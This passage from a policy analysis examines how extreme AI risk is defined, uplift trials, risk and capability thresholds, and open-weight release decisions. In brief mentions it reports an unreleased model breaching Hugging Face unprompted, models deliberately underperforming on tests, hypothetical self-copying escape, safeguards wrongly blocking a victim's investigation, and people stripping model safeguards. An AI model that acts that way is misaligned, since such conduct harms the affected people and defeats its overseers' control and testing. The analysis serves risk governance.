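Defenders of the method can reply that the argument from the 20% figure is circular. A model that is no more capable than the ones people have already downloaded should add very little risk, so ten such releases would add very little too. This is a good defence of a release like Meta's if the tests are accurate, but tests are often too imprecise to detect a small increase. On a set of 40 challenges, solving one more raises the score by 2.5 percentage points, and a difference of one or two challenges could easily be luck. A series of models could therefore each be judged "comparable"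 to the last and still improve steadily. Meta also did not test what malicious users could achieve by retraining the model, though it said it intended to in future evaluations.

Another reply is that defences also improve. If better security cut the chance of an attack by 15% between releases, the net increase each time would be only 2%, and ten releases would raise the chance by about 22% in total. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step is therefore important, because someone has to check whether defences have kept pace rather than assume that they will.

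Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. That would help, but a developer can easily overlook its rivals' contributions to the trend, and the recommendation does not specify how large an increase is too large. A regulator would be better placed to do the review.

A drafter could also set the baseline at a fixed date. Every developer would then compare its model with the tools available on, say, 1 January 2023, no matter what other companies had published since. If the rule allowed the risk to double from its level on that date, the first three releases in the table would pass and the fourth would fail.

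The developer of the fourth model might call this unfair, because it would be held responsible for risks that the first three had created. Stopping the fourth release also wouldn't recall the others, so it would only prevent the chance of an attack from rising from about 1.7% to 2.1%. A limit on total risk, like a fishing quota, is hardest on whoever comes last, but without one no developer has a reason to stop.

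A fixed date also becomes harder to use as time passes. The 2023 internet no longer exists, and attackers and defenders have both changed what they do. Choosing an earlier date makes the rule stricter. SB 53's exclusion avoids choosing a date by leaving all foundation models out of the baseline, but that baseline still changes whenever someone publishes the same information in another form.

Requiring both comparisons is probably the most practical solution. The increase over today's tools shows what one release would change, and the increase since a fixed date shows whether the total has become too large. A developer would report both, and a regulator would set a limit on the total.

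### What the uplift trials found

All these comparisons need an estimate of uplift, the measured improvement a model gives a person at a task compared with a stated alternative. The best way to measure it is to give some people the model, give similar people the alternative, and compare their results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.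 The researchers judging the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main test, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that AI was no help. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet-only group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%.

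The researchers had expected many more people to succeed, about 19% with the internet alone and 40% with AI. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial like this would therefore usually miss an effect that many regulators would call material.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their original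 one, so its result deserves less weight than a planned one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling equipment is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The gap is much larger for work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems. Those with AI, using similar models from 2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that experts attempted, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study had only 57 participants, and the researchers could not rule out that some people in the internet group secretly used AI.

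The two studies are compatible, because answering a hard question about laboratory work is different from doing the work. A developer shouldn't treat a high score on written questions as a measure of real-world uplift, or the laboratory trial as proof of safety. A definition that refers to uplift should specify the task, the users and the alternative, as Kapoor and colleagues' first steps would require.

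The laboratory trial can't settle the question for models released in 2026. Its confidence interval applies only to the models participants used, nearly all of which came out before August 2025. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that hindered participants, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was also easier than real life in that participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It included no trained biologists, who might benefit more or less than novices. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

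Neither study measured what open-weight release adds. The laboratory trial compared unfiltered models with the internet, which is close to the baseline in SB 53's exclusion. To measure the effect of release, researchers would also need a group using the same models through an ordinary service, with filters on and the developer monitoring for abuse. They would also need to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, because the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by each attempt's chance of success. A service that closes suspicious accounts might reduce the number of attempts without making the model less helpful to the remaining users.

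Some evidence suggests that safeguards on such services were weak in 2025. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could also be useful for weapons. If criminals found it equally easy, publishing the weights of those models would have added less risk than it seems. But the participants had no reason to hide their use of the models, whereas a criminal on a monitored service might have lost the account or come to the attention of the police. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

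## Turning the definition into a test: likelihood and capability thresholds

For almost any capable AI model, nobody can show that the chance of it contributing to 50,000 deaths is zero. So a developer can't decide whether to release a model knowing only how bad an outcome must be to count as extreme. Someone also has to choose a risk tolerance, the highest likelihood of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept.

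Other dangerous industries have used risk thresholds for decades, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. AI developers didn't appear to have comparable limits in 2024, although 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul that year to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable.

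### Tightening the limit as deaths rise

Regulators often set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. They can draw the second as a line on a graph of deaths against frequency, so that a worse accident has to be rarer. A simple formula for such a line is:

tolerated chance per year = reference chance × (reference deaths ÷ deaths)ᵏ

Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10 people. The exponent k then determines how fast the limit tightens:

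| Deaths in one event | Proportional rule (k = 1) | Square rule (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 50,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 25 billion |

An attack that kills 50,000 people kills 5,000 times as many as the reference event, so the proportional rule requires it to be 5,000 times rarer. Both then have the same expected toll, an average of one death per century. The square rule requires the attack to be 25 million times rarer (5,000 × 5,000), which cuts its expected toll to one death every 500,000 years.

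The argument for the stricter rule is that one huge disaster does damage beyond the deaths it causes. It can overwhelm hospitals, empty a city and perhaps bring down a government, while 5,000 separate accidents with the same total death toll would not. The argument against it is that a death in a small accident matters just as much as a death in a disaster. A regulator who followed the square rule strictly might spend a fortune on preventing one unlikely catastrophe and neglect cheap ways to save more lives.

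Real limits vary even more than these two rules do. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance ranges from 1 in 1 million a year under British rules on transporting dangerous substances to 1 in 100 billion under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. The British rules treat anything above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and the Swiss rules anything above 1 in 1 billion. The square rule's figure of 1 in 10 million is well within what the British rules accept but 100 times the upper Swiss limit.

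As these examples show, regulators often use two limits. Between them, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means spending on safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule gives an operator a reason to keep reducing risk after it has met the upper limit, though critics call it vague and say it can hold back useful technology.

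A drafter who borrowed one of these numbers for AI would also have to specify what it covers. If 20 developers could each release a model with a 1-in-5-million chance of causing the attack, the combined chance would be about 1 in 250,000. American space regulators faced a similar problem with rocket launches. They first set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

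Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period for the limit would fit the business year, but point out that it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. If the danger already exists without AI, they would usually apply the limit to the risk a model adds. They would measure that added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

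### Why nobody can measure AI risk that finely

A tolerance of 1 in 5 million is useful only if someone can tell whether a model exceeds it. A record with no attacks can't show this. If the annual chance of an attack stayed constant, ten years without one would rule out only a chance above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence.

Aviation has good statistics because there are so many flights, but there is little data from past AI incidents, so analysts have to rely on models and expert judgement. Researchers also have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues regard the lack of reliable estimates as the main limitation of risk thresholds, and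 recommend that for now the thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also warns that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. It recommends aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds and leaving a margin of safety.

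There has been some progress since then. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a method that breaks an attack into steps, makes a baseline estimate of each step for an attacker without AI, and then uses test results and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes it. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. But the paper still lists as an open problem the basic task of combining test scores, usage records, incident reports and uplift studies into one estimate. It also cautions that a single risk score can hide the uncertainty behind it and look more precise than it is.

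### From ability to harm

Developers therefore test mainly for abilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer treats as a sign that severe harm has become possible. When a model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards. But a dangerous ability leads to deaths only if several other things also happen. The table shows these steps for a biological attack that kills at least 50,000 people, with invented figures for each step.

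| Link | What has to be estimated | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Chance that the model really gives the help its test score suggests | 50% | 100% |
| Access | Chance that a hostile group can use it without effective safeguards | 1% | 50% |
| Attempt | Number of groups that would try each year if they had access | 0.1 | 5 |
| Success | Chance that an attempt produces and releases a working weapon | 0.1% | 5% |
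| Harm | Chance that the release kills at least 50,000 people | 1% | 20% |

Multiplying the low guesses gives an annual chance of 1 in 200 million, which is well within the proportional rule's limit. Multiplying the high guesses gives 1 in 40, or 125,000 times the limit. The five guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but even if the range were a thousand times narrower, its top would still be 5,000 times its bottom.

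A capability test mostly measures the first link, and does so imperfectly. According to Ziosi and colleagues, testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result. Raman and colleagues add that a model might deliberately do badly on a test.

The developer has to estimate or assume the rest:

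- **Access** depends on whether the safeguards work and whether anyone steals the weights. A developer can test its safeguards against people trying to get round them, but it can't test them against every trick that someone will think of later.
- **Attempt** depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack. Intelligence agencies know more about this than any AI company does.
- **Success** is what uplift trials try to measure, though so far with substitute tasks and small numbers of people.
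- **Harm** depends on the weapon, the place and the response, none of which the developer controls.

In principle, a developer could calculate a capability threshold from its risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues recommend a version of this, in which the developer sets the tolerance, maps the ways a capability could lead to harm, and then finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed that tolerance.

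Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 5 million a year. The developer assumes that one group a year would attempt an attack if it could, that the group has a 10% chance of getting round the safeguards, and that a working weapon has a 10% chance of killing 50,000 people. The risk then stays within the tolerance only if fewer than 1 in 50,000 attempts succeed. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to see no successes in about 150,000 attempts. The largest comparable laboratory trial described above had 153 participants.

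So the calculation can't produce a usable test score yet. It is still worth doing because the developer has to write down the 10% figures, which outsiders can then challenge. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely this was. That can make a threshold too strict if, for example, attackers can't get the materials, or too lax if the number of attackers grows while the model's score stays the same.

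Raman and colleagues would be cautious about every unknown link. They accept that a novice learning about weapons from a model might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of using a weapon successfully. But since nobody can estimate that chance reliably, they would set the threshold as if the knowledge were dangerous. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would set it where a model is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the internet and scientific papers. They define a "substantial" increase only as more than a detectable one, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets the threshold.

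Evaluators also have to decide how to handle uncertainty in a test result. Raman and colleagues say they can compare either the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold. In the laboratory trial, the average result showed no benefit from AI, but the interval extended past a doubling of the success rate. If the threshold were a doubling, the models would pass if evaluators used the average but fail if they used the upper end. Using the upper end is safer, but a developer could then fail just because its study was small. This may give developers a good incentive to run larger studies.

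### OpenAI's "Critical" level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. It describes a model at the "High" level as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". High capability requires safeguards, and Critical capability requires stronger ones, including during development.

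SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* describes two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or it can carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that, based on internal tests and the views of experts, the company could not rule out Critical capability. After more testing, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model met the threshold.

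OpenAI acted before the second announcement. By mid-August it had paused many Astra-related and cyber-related research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. This was close to the stricter of the two options above, since the company responded to a possibility the evidence couldn't rule out. The pause also shows the main advantage of a capability threshold, which is that a developer can act on a test result before anyone has been hurt.

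The Critical rating is good evidence of Astra's abilities but much weaker evidence of the likelihood of extreme harm. OpenAI's description applies to a model "with the right tools and access", so it assumes the access link, and it omits how many people would attempt an attack. It covers part of the success link, because breaking into a well-defended test system is much closer to a real attack than answering questions about viruses is to making a virus. Crossing a capability threshold for cyberattacks is therefore probably better evidence of danger than crossing one for biological weapons.

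The last link is still uncertain. Even NotPetya, the costliest of the four outages described earlier, fell well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An AI system that broke into a hundred companies might steal their files, which would probably cause far less damage than that, or it might shut down a power grid for a month, which might well cause more. Finding out which is more likely would require studying the targets as well as the model.

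The attempt link may not need a hostile group. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, separate from Astra, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a model might start an attack by itself, counting terrorists and criminals will underestimate the number of attempts, and withholding the model from the public won't remove the risk. This is a good reason for OpenAI to require safeguards during development as well as before release.

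The Astra case also shows that much of the framework was unfinished. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, faulted the April 2025 version for setting no level of assurance and said that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, OpenAI was rewriting it as its models approached or crossed thresholds, many of which dated from 2023.

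Rewriting the rules at that point was sensible if the old ones were inadequate. But a threshold is supposed to commit a company to a response before it has a valuable product waiting for approval. If the company decides how to respond only after the model has crossed the threshold, the threshold works more as a warning than as a limit on what the company can do.

### What company frameworks leave unstated

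OpenAI is not unusual in having no stated limit on likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Meta earned most of its score for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but didn't set a risk tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

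No company combined a severity with a probability, so none of the frameworks limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be, as the British and Swiss rules do for tunnels and dangerous cargo. No company explained how it had decided what risk was acceptable, and almost none had sought outside advice on it.

The study also found gaps related to three links in the chain. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on monitoring risks outside the model, such as changes in what attackers can do, which affects the attempt and success links. None scored above 10% on setting numerical standards for safeguards against misuse, which affects the access link. Stelling and colleagues gave the example of requiring that attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time.

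Companies usually describe their safeguards in words instead. One standard in the Anthropic policy in the study was that attackers with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm. The aim is reasonable, but someone has to judge what counts as "realistic", "highly unlikely", "consistently" and "greatly". Suppose testers get past the safeguards in 3% of attempts. Anthropic could call this a pass because 3% is not consistent, while a critic could call it a failure because an attacker can try 100 times.

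These scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, which had helped the company G42 write its framework, and that framework came third. They scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they acknowledged that their scoring was partly subjective. A company could also lose marks for declining to state a probability that it had no sound way to estimate.

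That last point is only a partial defence, because a company can say what risk it would accept without being able to measure the risk its models pose. If it states a limit of a 1-in-1-million annual chance of 50,000 deaths, outsiders can object to the figure and will notice if the company later changes it to 1 in 100,000. A company that states no limit still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, but nobody else can tell how much.

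### Should capability thresholds decide?

Koessler and colleagues think that developers should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help set them. The best reason is that capability tests are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. A laboratory can repeat a hacking test or let another organisation run it, but no one can run repeated trials to check an estimate of how often terrorists will use a model over the next ten years.

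Capability thresholds are also harder to argue away just before a release. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that can break into a well-defended system unaided, and its newest model does so in 12 of 20 tests. Its managers would struggle to claim that the model is below the threshold. If the company had instead promised to keep the annual chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 5 million, they could lower their estimate of the number of attackers and release the model. Koessler and colleagues recognised that risk thresholds give companies this incentive to produce low estimates.

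As one remedy, they suggest splitting the estimate between people. To estimate how much a model increases the risk of a biological attack, a company could ask a different expert about each step: planning the weapon, acquiring the materials, producing enough of them, preparing them for use and releasing them. An expert who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the final answer. The method wouldn't help if all five experts shared the company's optimism, so Koessler and colleagues also suggest using more external and varied assessors.

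The main objection to capability thresholds is that they still require a judgement about risk, only at an earlier stage. Someone at the company had to decide that the Critical threshold should be exploiting "many" well-defended systems rather than one. That decision depends on beliefs about access, attempts and harm, even if nobody wrote them down. Without a common measure of risk, the levels may also be inconsistent across domains. A company's threshold for biological weapons might correspond to a 1-in-1,000 chance of severe harm, and its threshold for cyberattacks to a 1-in-10 chance, even though both have the same name and trigger similar safeguards.

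Capability thresholds can also miss danger that doesn't show up in a test of one model. Raman and colleagues point out that several models working together may do better than any of them alone. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave no safety margin for errors in testing, safeguards that fail, or improvements users make later, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and better tools could raise its score by 15 points, the developer should act at 65.

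The right size for the margin depends on who makes the final decision, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to keep it small. OpenAI's own staff make its determinations. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), these "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company also now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It has begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These are real checks, and OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, to give itself more time to meet its standards. But the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough still work for, or oversee, the company that wants to release the model.

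In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to show that they meet it. A similar arrangement could suit AI, since regulators and developers each have part of the information. A regulator could publish the level of risk it would tolerate and, with help from intelligence agencies, how many groups it assumes would attempt an attack. Developers would then test their models and safeguards, and would have to explain any threshold that would keep risk within that level only if there were fewer attackers than the regulator assumed.

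## How the definition changes the decision to release a model

How much the definition of extreme risk affects the decision to publish a model's weights depends on where the danger comes from. A low threshold covers attacks that publication could make much more likely, while a very high one may cover only disasters that could happen whether or not the weights are public.

### The case for withholding some models

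Seger and colleagues argued roughly as follows:

1. Some highly capable models will soon be able to contribute to extreme harm.
2. People who download a model can remove its safeguards.
3. A developer can't take a model back after publishing it.
4. Publishing such a model will probably help attackers more than defenders.
5. Developers can get many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways.

They concluded that some models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially".

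The evidence that people can remove safeguards has grown since 2023. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open models and found their safeguards cheap and easy to remove. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without making it worse at its tasks.

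Guerra also pointed out that getting information from a model is only a small step towards a biological attack, and that people can get round the safeguards on closed models too.

The developer of a closed model can at least respond when that happens. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

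It is harder to show that openness favours attackers. With ordinary software, publishing a flaw usually helps defenders, because attackers would probably have found it anyway and an automatic update can fix it completely. Seger and colleagues borrowed a set of questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to test whether the same is true of AI:

- Would each side have got the knowledge anyway?
- How well can each side use it?
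- How many people will work on defences?
- Do good fixes exist?
- How easily do the fixes spread?

AI models do badly on the last two. Researchers often can't locate the source of a fault inside a large model, their fixes tend to be partial, and users may not install them. Seger and colleagues still called their conclusion tentative, because the balance will vary with the model and its uses.

Browser developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so attackers can use the fix to find and exploit the flaw in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research organisation's work on the subject, summarises a recent test in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The test didn't measure how much the model helps defenders, so it supports only the part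 of the claim about attackers.

The best alternative to open release depends on why a developer wants openness. A developer that wants outsiders to look for faults can pay for reports of them. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in credits, though few revealed anything its own testers had missed. If the developer wants safety researchers to study the model's internals, it can give each vetted group a copy with a unique fingerprint, which might help trace a leak.

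Another option is staged release, in which the developer offers increasingly powerful versions through a service and watches how people use each one before offering the next. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, that is good evidence that people would misuse an open version.

These alternatives also have drawbacks. Staged release delays the benefits and gives competitors time to win customers. A company that chooses which researchers get access may favour those who are unlikely to embarrass it, so Seger and colleagues suggested that an independent body could choose them instead.

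Their five recommendations follow from the argument. Developers and governments should accept that some models will be too risky to publish at first. Developers should rigorously assess the risks, including those from people modifying the model, and consider alternatives to open release. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on detailed standards for which parts of a model to publish. Governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough.

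### Reasons to publish anyway

Openness can help defenders at least as directly as it helps attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead. The case is awkward for supporters of structured access because controls meant to stop attackers hindered the victim's investigation.

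In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

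They may each be right about different defenders. A technology company can start using an open model the day it comes out, whereas a hospital may have to wait for its software suppliers. Developers of closed models could partly answer the objection by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, but many organisations will not think to apply until someone has attacked them.

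Safety research also benefits from open weights. AISI warns about what open models can do in cyberattacks, but it needs access to weights for some of its own research. In 2023, Seger and colleagues accepted that studying a model's internal workings requires nearly full access, though they thought the techniques weren't yet mature enough for the largest models. Giving copies to vetted groups would serve established laboratories well, but it would be less useful to a talented student unknown to any company.

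Another argument for openness is that it spreads power. Stability AI's Emad Mostaque defended publishing Stable Diffusion by objecting to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues shared the concern but thought open weights would do less to address it than people hoped, because few outsiders can afford to train a leading model and the original developer can build outsiders' improvements into its own products. Both points are true, but anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using the model if the developer raises its prices, changes its rules or goes bankrupt.

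If keeping the best models in a few hands made a permanent dictatorship more likely, withholding weights would itself carry an existential risk in Ord's sense. The U.S. Code definition counts only extinction, so an analysis using it would leave out the risk of dictatorship.

The most practical objection is that a developer achieves little by withholding a model if a rival publishes an equally dangerous one. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already published R1, an open model that scored higher on some general benchmarks. The Centre acknowledges that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities, so R1 may well have been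 the safer of the two. But if a rival does catch up, withholding a model only delays the danger, and the value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do in that time.

### One model, four disasters

Suppose a developer has to choose between offering a new model through structured access and publishing its weights. Its analysts estimate the annual chance that the model will lead to each of four types of disaster, leaving out cases that would have happened without it. The figures are invented.

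| Disaster | Annual chance, structured access | Annual chance, open weights | Expected yearly harm, structured access | Expected yearly harm, open weights | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack that kills 200 people | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2 deaths | 2 deaths | 1.8 deaths |
| B: outage that costs $20 billion | 0.2% | 0.6% | $40 million | $120 million | $80 million |
| C: attack that kills 50,000 people | 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 deaths | 25 deaths | 20 deaths |
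| D: extinction of 8 billion people | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 deaths | 8,000 deaths | None |

In the analysts' scenario, the model escapes from the developer's computers before anyone decides whether to publish it, so publishing it doesn't change the probability of extinction.

The next table shows which disasters each definition covers and therefore how much of the added harm an official using that definition would count. It assumes that the attacks involve a weapon on SB 53's list of causes.

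| Definition | Disasters covered | Harm added by release each year |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in the U.S. Code | D | None |
| Extreme risk for Shevlane and colleagues | C and D | 20 deaths |
| Extreme risk for Seger and colleagues | C and D, and perhaps B | 20 deaths and up to $80 million |
| Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | A, C and D, and perhaps B | 21.8 deaths and up to $80 million |

For an official who uses the extinction definition, the model has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths a year whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Restricting release would therefore be pointless, and the official would want the developer to make the model safer or not build it.

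An official who uses either definition of extreme risk also counts the attack that kills 50,000 people. Making the weights public makes that attack five times as likely, which is a reason to restrict release. The outage is less certain to count. Its $20 billion cost is well below Shevlane and colleagues' figure of hundreds of billions, but the outage could still count as disruption to a key societal function if enough people lost an important service for long enough.

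SB 53's lower threshold also covers the attack that kills 200 people. Publishing the model makes this attack ten times as likely, the largest proportional increase in the table, but adds only 1.8 expected deaths to the 20 already counted. Lowering the threshold from tens of thousands of deaths to 50 therefore barely changes the case against releasing this model.

The choice of threshold would matter much more for a weaker model that could help with only the smaller attack, because only the lower threshold would cover that attack.

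Under each of these definitions, the decision also depends on the benefits of release. If publishing the weights would speed up medical research enough to save 30 lives a year, and the official counts every expected death equally, those lives outweigh the 21.8 expected deaths. An official who gives extra weight to very large disasters might still refuse to publish them.

A strict risk tolerance could rule out both open weights and structured access. The proportional rule in the previous section allowed a 1-in-5-million annual chance of an attack that kills 50,000 people. The chance for this model is 1 in 2,000 with open weights, or 2,500 times the limit. With structured access it is 1 in 10,000, still 500 times the limit. A regulator who applied that rule would have to bar the developer from offering the model in any form until its safeguards were much better.

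### Does the danger come from release or development?

In *To open-source or to not open-source*, Justin Bullock was unsure whether the more extreme risks come from publishing models or simply from developing and deploying more capable ones. In the example, the answer depends on the disaster. Publishing the weights accounts for 90% of the open model's risk of the smaller attack, 80% of its risk of the larger one, two-thirds of its risk of the outage and none of its risk of extinction.

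Bullock wanted to compare the sum of all the risks with the total benefit. For the open model, the risks sum to about 8,027 expected deaths a year. Almost all of these come from development, with fewer than 22 from release.

But the total depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which is the least reliable number in the table. If the true chance were one in a billion, extinction would contribute only eight expected deaths, and release would account for more than 60% of the total.

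The assumption that release has no effect on the chance of extinction is just as fragile. Suppose publishing the weights raises that chance by a tenth, because somebody downloads the model and removes the restrictions that keep it from copying itself. Release then adds 800 expected deaths a year, 40 times as many as through the attack that kills 50,000. Even if every $10 million of damage from the outage counts as a death, the other three disasters add only about 30. An official who cares only about extinction would then have a very strong reason to restrict release.

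Release could also lower the chance of extinction, perhaps by a tenth, if outside researchers used the published weights to find a better way to control such systems. That would prevent 800 expected deaths. A change of less than 0.3% in that chance, up or down, would match the added deaths from both attacks. Nobody can measure a change that small or say with much confidence which direction it would take, so a developer who adds everything up will be deciding mostly on a guess about extinction.

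It seems better to decide separately whether to run a model and whether to release it. Release matters a great deal for deliberate misuse, and a developer can learn something useful about that risk by testing modified versions of its model. The risk of losing control begins earlier, during development, because a company has to train, test and often use a model internally before publishing it. The Hugging Face breach happened at that stage. Even a company that has safely kept its weights private still has to decide whether to run the model.

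### Matching policies to definitions

The main policies act at different points, so each suits some disasters better than others.

| Policy | Disasters it suits best | Definition that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duties | All four, as a minimum | Low threshold, as in SB 53 |
| Staged release | B and C, if defenders can use the time | Extreme risk |
| Structured access | B and C, if the safeguards work | Extreme risk |
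| Licence to release a model | C | Extreme risk |
| Licence to train a model | C and D | Extreme or existential risk |
| Halt to development | D | Existential or extinction risk |

SB 53 uses the first of these policies and does not require developers to keep any weights private. The developer in the example could publish its model in California if it met the act's publication and reporting duties, even though the model poses a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. Anyone who describes a model as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 should therefore make clear that this classification doesn't by itself make the release illegal.

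Governments could also rely on liability, which lets victims sue a developer that was careless. Seger and colleagues considered liability more flexible than regulation, but noted that courts can act only after the harm and that victims may struggle to prove the developer caused it if a criminal chose to carry out the attack.

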